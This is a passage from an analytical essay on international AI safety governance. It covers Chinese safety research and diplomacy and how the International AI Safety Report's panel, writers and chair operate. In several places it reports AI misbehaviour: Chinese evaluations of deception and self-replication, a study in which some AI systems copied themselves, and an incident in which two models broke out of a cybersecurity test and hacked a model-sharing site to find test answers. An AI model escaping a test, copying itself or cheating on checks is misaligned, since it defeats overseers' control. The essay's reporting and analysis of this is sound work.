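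Tse's position is the least official and perhaps the most useful. Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and hosts a safety forum at the conference. In 2025 it also held a workshop on AI crises with the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua, under a rule that lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Concordia also supplies much of what English-language readers know about AI safety in China. Because it connects Chinese and foreign experts, it has an interest in making the Chinese side look serious, but its newsletter is fairly candid. For instance, the newsletter describes Chinese companies' accounts of their safety practices as "relatively generic".

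### Scientist, employee or envoy

A Tsinghua professor who signs a statement on red lines may be giving a scientific opinion, raising Tsinghua's profile and helping China look responsible, all at the same time. The question of which he is really doing probably has no answer, so it is more useful to ask what he isn't free to say.

AIR Net's founders want researchers to take a "neutral, responsible, and long-term perspective". On the same page, the Beijing institute that Zeng directs says its work helps to "amplify China's voice". A researcher can pursue both aims unless the evidence embarrasses China, in which case he has to choose between them.

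Some signs suggest that the Chinese participants don't just repeat the official line. The Chinese government promotes open-weight models, and the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) calls open source and openness "vital pathways" to inclusive AI. Three months earlier, Yao and Zhang had signed the Dialogues' London statement, which asked developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. Neither man criticised Chinese policy by name, but a Chinese developer that followed their advice would have to change what it releases.

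Western participants also have ties to companies and governments. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was also advising Elon Musk's company xAI when he signed in Shanghai, Sam Bowman works for Anthropic, and Bengio chairs a report for the British government. Former officials from both sides have signed, including Fu Ying, once China's vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson of Ireland.

The main difference is how risky it is to dissent. Bengio can attack Canadian policy in a newspaper and expect to keep his job. An employee of an American AI company may have to keep its secrets, but he can criticise his government and, within reason, his competitors. A Chinese academic who publicly attacked Beijing's AI policy would be taking a much larger risk. So Chinese scientists who sign a text that doesn't criticise China may still have criticisms. Their signatures on a text that would restrain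 Chinese laboratories are better evidence of what they think.

### What Chinese laboratories test

Research is easier to judge than signatures because other scientists can repeat it. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a test of 18 leading models. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, lists seven areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion.

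The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. None had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result is out of date, given the hacking abilities that the London signatories described nine months later.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied self-replication alone and reached a more alarming result. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues gave 32 AI systems the software tools to act on a computer and tested whether each could produce a working copy of itself. Eleven (34%) succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer, so an AI system doesn't need to be at the frontier to copy itself. But copying files that are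 already within reach is much easier than breaking out of a guarded data centre, so the study shows only one component of an escape.

The Shanghai laboratory has also tried to build a safer model, SafeWork-R1, by further training an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and rewarding safe reasoning. The researchers reported an average improvement of about 47% on safety benchmarks with no loss of general ability. High benchmark scores don't guarantee good behaviour in situations that the benchmarks omit.

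Western safety researchers would recognise nearly everything in this work, including the red lines, the reasoning models and the fear of deception. In Haas's terms, the Chinese laboratories have joined an existing epistemic community more than they have challenged it. Zhou's "45-degree law" is more distinctive. He wants safety to improve in proportion to capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. The idea suits a government that wants both development and safety, because development can continue as long as safety keeps up. On a strict reading, though, developers would have to slow down whenever safety fell behind, and Zhou would need an accepted measure of safety to show when that had happened.

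Chinese safety research has grown much faster than American research, by ETO's count of articles. Conference programmes have changed less. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, up from 15 the year before.

### From the Politburo to *Qiushi*

Not all Chinese policy comes from Xi Jinping. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who describes a "world of ideas" in which intellectuals help to inspire and frame policy. Few scientists could hope for better access than Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, in April 2025.

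That July, Zheng told the World AI Conference that AI was showing an ability to improve itself. Once it ran its own training, he said, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that rapid deployment might give a country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. That warning is in tension with the government's "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy.

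There is no public evidence that the Politburo heard the same warning in April. Safety took up one slide of Zheng's July talk, and Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. He may have raised the issue with the Politburo in April or formed his view later.

Since then, senior officials have given the subject more prominence. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that people must always control AI. In 2026 Xi gave the opening address himself, and the chair's statement urged leading AI companies to develop their models "with prudence".

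*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further on 16 November 2026, when it published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

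Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). He was more reserved two years earlier, when he judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress.

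The warning looks less dramatic in the context of the full essay, where it is a single sentence after passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then discusses inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models. The byline gives no post or institution, so some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. But the editors evidently didn't regard the sentence as a slip, because they kept it in a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the Qiushi website 11 days later.

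The demand that AI remain under human control appears in almost the same words in the chair's July statement and in the essay's proposals, which the website published separately as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). The chair's statement does not mention a threat to human survival. Human control therefore looks like settled policy, while extinction is a topic the party lets its theorists discuss.

### Where the concern came from

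Supporters of international exchanges would like to credit them with this change, and their best evidence is Geoffrey Hinton's trip to Shanghai in July 2025, apparently his first to China. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that one of his main aims was to discuss AI deception at the Dialogues. Before the World AI Conference opened, he and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and told him that AI "must remain under human control". A scientist who had come for the Dialogues therefore spoke to senior officials, although the official accounts of these meetings don't specify which risks came up with Chen.

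A year later, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) cited the estimate Hinton gave in Shanghai of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would escape human control completely. The commentary, published on the *Qiushi* website, was about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong wrote it in response to an accident in America that month, when two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find material on the test. Zhong compared them to a candidate who climbs out of the examination hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

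The commentary gives some support to both explanations. An American accident prompted it, and Zhong drew the argument largely from foreign thinkers, including Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who imagined an AI that turns the planet into paper clips. Zhong also quoted Yann LeCun, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. None of this required a private meeting between scientists, since Bostrom's example is more than 20 years old and Hinton's estimate is public.

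Other evidence counts against the exchanges' influence. Zhang Xiaoru's survey for the state news agency Xinhua, *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026), traced that year's worries to new products. It cited OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular despite the risk of leaking its users' data, and Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in common software. China's ambassador to the UN had called for a stop button for AI before the Dialogues existed. If Zheng had never spoken publicly about frontier safety before July 2025, he can't have signed any of the earlier joint statements.

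The exchanges probably made it easier for Chinese officials to take catastrophic risk seriously, because eminent people explained it to them in person. But the accidents and new capabilities of 2026 seem a more likely reason for the sharper language. *Qiushi*'s editors could still have written about the Hugging Face break-in if the Dialogues had never met.

### Networks that China convenes

China now runs its own gatherings and organisations. The largest gathering is the World AI Conference, which is a trade fair and a diplomatic event as well as a place to discuss safety. In 2026 the organisers expected more than 140 forums and 300 product launches. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, organised the conference's first plenary session on safety in 2025. At that session an official of the state planning agency confirmed that several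 institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", which no official had said in public before.

The association released an updated set of voluntary commitments for AI companies at the session. Five companies had joined the original 17, and all 22 promised to take part in international discussions of safety. The update also broadened a promise on frontier research to cover preventing risks, but dropped its references to AI agents and AI in robots. Concordia AI observes that the new text does not define the frontier risks, so companies have a lot of room to decide what they have promised.

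The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) is made up of individual researchers. Yi Zeng and Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh launched it in November 2025 under an alliance of scientific organisations linked to the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas investment. Of its 30 expert members, 22 (73%) work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, a larger share than Western institutions had among the signatories in Venice or Shanghai.

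The other eight include people at institutions in Brazil, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, countries with no signatory on the Dialogues' first four statements. AIR Net describes two more members as "originally Brazil" and "originally Kenya", which makes the list look more international than a count by institution would. The network has widened the range of disciplines more convincingly, since seven of the Chinese members work in law, philosophy, psychology or international relations. But its founding statement is about the duties of researchers in general and proposes no limits on AI systems, so it seems unlikely to inconvenience anyone.

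The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is far more ambitious, because its members are governments. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica followed within about two weeks, as CCTV News reported in *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China is still setting up WAICO.

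WAICO reaches governments that the Dialogues have never involved. Its stated purpose is to help countries in the Global South develop, use and govern AI, and a foreign ministry spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and training. This could eventually produce more safety experts in Togo or Tanzania, since people need experience with advanced AI to test it well. So far, WAICO has only promised this help, and it has not published a programme of safety research.

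Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. This conflicts with Chinese documents. The chair's statement endorses the UN's scientific panel and a central role for the UN, and WAICO is open to all countries. But WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, China wrote the first proposal, and none of the members named above is Western, so it looks like a second centre for AI governance, even if China would not describe it that way.

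A second centre need not divide countries into separate blocs. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, so a government can evidently draw on both. Some experts also work with both Chinese and international groups. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-chairs a network under Chinese auspices, and Xue advises that network and also signs the Dialogues' statements. The risk is greater for countries with few specialists, which may have to choose which meetings to attend. If Tanzania has two specialists and both spend the year on WAICO, neither will contribute to other bodies.

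### Diplomacy or real concern?

A sceptic would say that China talks about AI safety to win international support and embarrass the United States, and there is plenty of material to support that view. In a commentary, Zhong blamed the Hugging Face break-in on the American preference for letting markets lead, and Qing Yuan attacked export controls and exclusive clubs of rich countries. The 2025 conference also released an action plan on global AI governance with detailed safety proposals, but did so under its own name and named no government body to carry it out.

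The essay's proposed remedies are also oddly mild. Qing Yuan raises the possibility of human extinction but recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rivals need to build trust through projects that work before they attempt harder ones. That is sensible diplomacy, but someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon would surely begin with AI.

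American critics also point to the AI systems Chinese companies release. According to the think-tank report *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers make highly capable systems whose weights anyone can download. The report's purpose is to show that these systems threaten American security, so it isn't a neutral source on Chinese motives. But Chinese companies do release such weights, which is hard to reconcile with deep worry about misuse among Chinese officials.

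The reply to the sceptic relies on statements made for Chinese audiences. Zheng's Politburo briefing was not intended for foreigners, and *Qiushi* is written mainly for party members. Domestic guidance has also changed. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The laboratories also spend money and effort on tests that sometimes produce results unfavourable to Chinese models, whereas a government that wanted only good publicity could have just made speeches.

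China's binding rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, mostly govern what the systems may say, and Carnegie notes that the party's focus on the risks of online content is "unwavering". The framework that covers a wider set of dangers is non-binding guidance. This suggests that concern about those dangers is real among experts and growing among officials, but that the state has not yet made them a legal priority.

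Chinese engagement on AI safety can be both diplomatic and sincere. Wong (2026) argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that both countries have a strong interest in cooperating on AI safety even as they compete, since a misaligned system could endanger everyone. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's published record of the meeting adds little detail.

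Commercial behaviour may be the hardest test. The chief executive of Zhipu AI signed the Dialogues' Beijing statement, which draws a red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval and help. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu could pursue that goal without crossing the line if people approve and assist each step. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither the *Qiushi* essay nor the chair's statement calls for any company to slow down to allow time for checks.

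## International AI Safety Report: who nominates, who writes and who decides

The Dialogues' organisers invite the scientists who sign the statements. The International AI Safety Report's claim to be international rests instead on its Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. They include a Kenyan official, a Chinese professor and a Sony executive. The Report summarises the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI (AI that can perform many kinds of task) can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, but it recommends no policies. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio has chaired all three.

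### From Bletchley to the printed page

A country's right to nominate comes from its invitation to the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the notice that introduces the panel, gives seats to Britain and the other countries invited, 30 in all, and one each to the EU, the OECD and the UN. Mexico and New Zealand are on the panel although they weren't among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while South Africa, Argentina and Pakistan have no seat. By choosing whom to invite to a two-day meeting, British officials in effect also chose which governments would have a say in the Report for years afterwards.

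The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), took about a year to produce:

1. Planning, February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the work on the first edition, advised Bengio. After "extensive consultation", the team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI.
2. Recruitment, from June 2025. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, hired the experts under a contract with the British government.
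3. Drafting. Two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other writers produced the text. Outside specialists read early drafts.
4. Review. The panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society commented on a consolidated draft.
5. Revision. The writers and the chair considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate".

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of procedures, gives the chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". The panel advises him and should meet at least twice for each edition, with the chair presiding. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. If the panellists can't agree, the chair decides. They then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees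 can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This arrangement closely resembles the invented ministry panel described earlier, whose ten members commented while two researchers decided. It belongs on the same rung of Arnstein's ladder, placation. The real panellists have one protection the invented ones lacked, the right to a printed dissent. But the writers don't have to answer comments or publish them, so an outsider can't compare what the panellists asked for with what they got.

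The panel's influence may be somewhat greater than the rules suggest. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panellists for "initially shaping the report's scope", so at least some of their advice came before the drafting. The nominees also seem to have accepted their limited role, since the chair and the panel agreed the procedures between them, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government page that accompanied the first full edition. They can't have had long to negotiate, since the government published the procedures three months after the summit.

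There is no public sign that anyone has revised these rules. They applied only to the interim and first full editions and required a review before any further reports. The only change the UK government recorded to its notice between February 2024 and July 2025 was a new membership list. The chair and the panel may have agreed on new rules without publishing them there. If they agreed on none, the 2026 edition came out under procedures that had technically lapsed.

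Little seems to have changed in practice. The 2026 edition describes the panel in almost the same words, as advising the chair on content, but adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. The new wording makes clear how little the panellists control, and may have been meant to reassure governments that a seat on the panel didn't commit them to anything.

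### Ireland's dissent

At least one panellist has used the right to dissent. The interim edition's "Differing views" page has two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who was a senior manager at Ireland's public research funder.

In his first note, he described the text's tone as excessively negative and worried that readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the spread of information. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments done before developers build and release AI systems, and called the lack of this discussion a significant omission.

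None of the other 31 panellists added a note. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views, though the procedures also allow footnotes. The chair may have resolved every serious disagreement, panellists may have seen little point in a dissent that few people would read, or officials may have preferred to raise their objections privately. Both full editions acknowledge that experts disagree about many of the questions they cover, which makes the silence harder to interpret.

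In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe said he had then acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, among them Barry O'Sullivan, Susan Leavy and Alan Smeaton. He said the Irish group had objected to the treatment of fundamental rights in earlier drafts, and "the team in the UK" had dealt with this in later versions. Leavy, who works on AI ethics, also joined the project. Seoighe remembered her as part of the core writing group, but the 2025 edition lists her as a senior adviser. She wasn't a contributor to the interim edition.

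This is a success by the test of the Denver residents, who changed a plan they had no formal power over. A nominee objected, the text changed, and an expert from his country gained a place closer to the drafting. But the account is Seoighe's own, and the Irish could not make the change permanent because the chair also controls the scope of each new edition. The 2026 edition, for instance, no longer covers bias or privacy.

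Few other panellists seem to have described the process in public. Australia's first nominee, Bronwyn Fox, was chief scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, quotes CSIRO's chief scientist as calling the interim edition "brave and insightful", but the quote doesn't describe how the panel worked. Both panellists come from rich, English-speaking countries whose specialists already had many ways to reach the writers. An account from the Rwandan or Indonesian nominee would be much better evidence of whether the panel widened that access.

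### Officials and researchers

A government can nominate anyone it likes, and most have chosen officials. The UK government's July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*, has 33 seats, including two, for Australia and the Philippines, that were awaiting nominations. The job titles of the other 31 members divide roughly as follows.

| Type of post | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
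| Government or intergovernmental official | 18 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, US, EU, OECD, UN |
| Researcher at a university or research institute | 7 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
| Policy, advisory or innovation body close to government | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |
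| Company executive | 2 | Japan, Mexico |

Some of these choices are debatable. Three of the officials, from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, are science advisers, and a Chinese professor at a state academy is less independent of government than a Spanish one. The South Korean entry mistakenly describes Lee Kyoung Mu as an adviser to the "Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is the Nigerian nominee's job title. The table follows the 2025 edition, which lists Lee in the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University.

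All three African members work in or close to government. Mary Kerema is a deputy director in Kenya's ICT ministry, Olubunmi Ajala advises a Nigerian minister, and Crystal Rugege runs Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. None of them holds a university post, according to the list.

Officials can still be reasonable choices. An official can ask a country's specialists for comments, as Seoighe did, and take the findings straight to a minister. A professor may know much more about language models but have no access to the cabinet. Haas expected experts to gain influence by taking posts inside government, and the officials on the panel already hold such posts.

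But officials have less freedom to press a finding that embarrasses their government, and most have other jobs. The US nominee in July 2025, Abby Warren, was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, so her training was presumably in law. The panel therefore widens the Report's audience more than the expertise that goes into it. The membership list explicitly gives panellists a duty to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

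Of the 32 panellists in 2026, 25 had also served on the interim panel. By then all 30 countries except the United States had a nominee. Australia's seat had gone to Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) calls Zhu the country's "representative", but under the procedures Zhu advises the chair and can't commit Australia to anything.

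### One writer in 33

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists panellists nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Eighteen of the 29 nations are outside the West, and nine are in the Global South: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and the Philippines. The geographic makeup of the writers and their advisers is very different. This table groups panellists by the country that nominated them, and writers and advisers by institution.

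| Role | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists from non-Western countries | 18 of 32 | 18 of 33 | 18 of 32 |
| Writers below the chair at non-Western institutions | 2 of 17 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 33 |
| Senior advisers at non-Western institutions | 7 of 26 | 7 of 32 | 4 of 24 |

The one writer from a non-Western institution in 2026 is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. The four senior advisers from such institutions are Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. Two other writers are not included because they are independent. No writer or senior adviser works at an institution in Africa, India, South-East Asia, Japan or South Korea.

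The writing team almost doubled between the interim edition and 2026, but the number of writers from outside the West fell from two to one. The advisers also became less varied. Those who left include Alice Oh of KAIST in South Korea and Olubayo Adekanmbi, who worked for Data Science Nigeria when the interim edition came out. The decline may be accidental, since a single resignation makes a visible difference to numbers this small, but the low starting point is harder to explain by chance. The chair chooses the writers, though not the panel members, and the procedures required him to choose people from "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" but didn't mention countries.

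Some writers and advisers at Western institutions may bring in evidence from other regions, and counting contributors by institution doesn't show this. But they depend on Western employers, so including them does little to build expertise in Lagos or Jakarta.

The Chinese contributors come from a small circle. China's panellist, Yi Zeng, and the two Tsinghua advisers have all signed statements at the Dialogues, and Brian Tse, another regular signatory, runs Ng's employer. Nobody else from a Chinese institution served as a panellist, writer or senior adviser in 2026. The Report and the Dialogues therefore depend largely on the same few people for their links to Chinese science, and both would suffer if those people lost their standing in Beijing.

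Participation from outside the West has shrunk among the report's writers but widened among its reviewers. The number of civil society organisations that commented rose from 19 in the 2025 edition to 30 in 2026, and the number of companies from 14 to 18. The newcomers include the African Centre for Technology Studies, India's Digital Futures Lab and trade body NASSCOM, Kenya's Qhala, Rwanda's Digital Umuganda, and South Korea's Naver and LG AI Research. China's Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese developer is on the list for 2026.

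It is easier to include more people as reviewers than as writers. Someone in Nairobi can comment on a chapter in an afternoon, while a writer has to spend weeks on the work, argue with co-authors and know a large English-language literature. The organisers may also have had trouble finding available people with the right experience. That would be a reason to train and pay new writers as well as invite more reviewers.

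### Britain's many jobs

The British government commissions the Report, pays for it, owns the copyright and supplies much of the staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which commissioned the Report, also employs the British panellist, Chris Johnson, as its chief scientific adviser. Of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition, nine work for the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and five for Mila.

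The funding also goes from London to Montreal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025), an April procurement notice, explained that the institute needed an outside organisation to recruit, employ and pay the people who would produce the Report. In May the department gave Mila the contract, worth £720,000 over about ten months, without a competition. If all of it had gone to the 33 writers, each would have received less than £22,000, so pay can have been the main motive for few of them.

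There were sensible reasons to choose Mila. It had delivered the earlier editions with Bengio, and a competition would have taken time the project didn't have. But as a result, Bengio alone has the final say over who writes the report, and the institute he founded finds the writers and pays them with British public money. No institution outside Britain and Canada has a formal role in running the process.

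The secretariat's role is officially administrative, but it matters because its staff collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. A nominee's objection passes through them before it reaches the writer who might act on it. Seoighe's thanks to "the team in the UK" for the changes Ireland had wanted suggest that this role is important, but none of this shows that British officials have steered the findings. The UK government maintains that neither industry nor any government influenced the content. Dozens of officials and companies commented on the text, so that can't be literally true, and the government presumably means that none of them could dictate it.

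Britain has also promised to give up part of this role. In a January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government committed to providing the secretariat only "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It mentioned discussions under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the network of AI safety institutes. A year later the secretariat was still in the same two places, although the Report had its own website, separate from the British government's.

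Finding another host is difficult. A UN agency would give the Report more legitimacy in the countries the panel leaves out, but would probably work more slowly and involve more political bargaining. The network of safety institutes has the technical skills, but China wasn't among its founders. Britain is a tolerable host partly because it funds the Report and leaves the decisions to Bengio. Another government or body might want more control in return.

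For now, the political side of the Report is tied to the AI summits. Each edition has forewords by a British minister and a minister from the country that hosts or co-hosts the next summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to argue that AI safety in the Global South depends on fair access to computing power and data. A foreword is a prominent place for that argument, but it does not change the content of the chapters.

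### The United States leaves

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' nominee to the panel for the first two editions, and Warren had replaced him by July 2025. An interim update by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) listed 30 countries on the panel in November 2025. The edition published three months later listed 29, with only the United States missing.

Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. "The greater the consensus around the world, the better," he said. The Department of Commerce didn't respond to a request for comment, so it isn't clear whether the administration disliked the text or didn't want to join another international project. The administration had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have been withdrawing from international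 commitments in general.

It is also unclear what declining to sign means, because the procedures include no signature or vote. A government nominates someone, that person comments, and the chair publishes the report. Once the comments are in, a government can withhold only its name. The American withdrawal therefore had no formal effect on the text, and nobody outside the process knows whether it had an informal one. The writers may have softened a passage in the hope of keeping the United States involved, or they may have refused to.

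The 2026 edition's description of the panel made the loss easy to overlook. The 2025 edition had referred to nominees of 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN, while the 2026 edition referred to "over 30 countries and international organisations". That wording is accurate, since there were 29 countries and three organisations, but a hurried reader could take it to mean more than 30 countries.

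The United States gave up its seat but still had far more people working on the text than Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which kept their seats and had no writers. At least ten of the 33 writers work at American universities and research organisations, including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Princeton, as do several of the senior advisers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts.

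A nomination shows only that a government thought it worthwhile to have somebody take part, and that its experts had a chance to see the draft. That is useful, and for a country with few AI specialists it may be the only such chance. But a nomination doesn't show that the government accepts the findings, or that its nominee changed any of them. A country's researchers can also shape the text without a nomination, as the American case shows.

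The withdrawal still made the report less useful as common ground for negotiations, even if every sentence in it is correct, because one of the two main parties, the United States, had declined to endorse it. US companies build many of the most capable systems, and the US government can do more than almost any other to restrain them.

### How much should the chair decide?

The first argument for the chair's discretion is speed. The interim edition appeared six months after the Bletchley summit. The writers stopped work on the first full edition on 5 December 2024, and it came out on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten earlier systems on some of the hardest tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio (2025) responded by adding a note in his own name to *International AI Safety Report*. He admitted that until recently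 he had thought one of the results out of reach, and warned readers to consider the new capabilities when reading the chapters on risk. Thirty governments could hardly have agreed on such a note before publication.

Bengio made reasonable decisions about the interim edition's procedure and scope, but he acknowledged in it that the short schedule had forced difficult choices, with important issues left out or covered only briefly. He also kept companies out of that edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited their evidence for the next one.

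The other part of the defence is that the chair's discretion protects the report from political editing. Suppose a government whose companies release open-weight models dislikes a passage on how criminals misuse them. Under the 2024 procedures, its panellist can complain and print a dissent but can't remove the passage. If every government had to approve the text, the passage might be cut to a sentence that none of them objected to. If the United States had held a veto, it could have blocked the 2026 edition or demanded changes in return for its consent, rather than only withdrawing.

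Some arrangements fall between a veto and a purely advisory role. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal for the new UN panel, would let an advisory council amend a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed, and would also have the council approve the final text. The stated aim was political buy-in. Applied to the 31 members on the July 2025 list, the rule would have required 21 votes, so the 18 officials would have needed the support of at least three others to change the text. The rule would prevent a single government from changing the text, but not a broad coalition that disliked a finding.

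Critics could accept all of this and still object that the panel's nominees lend the Report the authority of some 30 governments and get very little control in return. The publicity makes matters worse. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the second edition, describes the Report as "backed by" the panel and "authored by" more than 100 experts, but Bengio and colleagues put the writing team at just over 30. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, its page on the interim edition, goes further and says the panel oversees the work, although the procedures give that role to the chair.

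The published record of the 2026 edition lists 92 authors: the chair, Yoshua Bengio, 33 writers, 24 senior advisers, two advisers to the chair and all 32 panellists. A Nigerian official who gave "technical feedback only" is therefore formally a co-author, despite having no power to change the text. Anyone who judges the Report's diversity from this list will greatly overestimate how many countries took part in writing it.

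The charge is fair about the publicity but less convincing as an argument for giving panellists control of the findings. Most panellists are officials, and a text that officials could rewrite would be less useful as a summary of science, including to poorer countries that can't produce their own. Panellists could reasonably have more power over the scope, because evidence alone can't settle what deserves attention. At present the same person has the final say on the scope and the findings.

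The choice of chair therefore matters. Bengio is one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and few others could have persuaded so many governments and researchers to take part. He is also a campaigner who co-founded the Dialogues and signed their calls for red lines. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he told Transformer, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. He is careful to separate the two roles, but a government that distrusts his politics can rely only on his word that he does so when editing the report.

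His choice of colleagues is somewhat reassuring. The 2026 contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a normal technology and that fears of superintelligence are a poor guide to policy. Neither signed a statement at the first four Dialogues. The Report covers a wider range of opinion than the Dialogues, even though its writers come from a narrower range of countries.

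The secretariat could answer much of the criticism by publishing the panel's comments alongside the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does with its reviewers' comments. This would delay the Report by no more than a few weeks. Nominees would still have no veto, but a Kenyan specialist could check whether her country's nominee had raised the problems she sees at work, and whether the writers had a good reason for leaving them out.

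## Singapore Consensus: how the research priorities were drafted and revised

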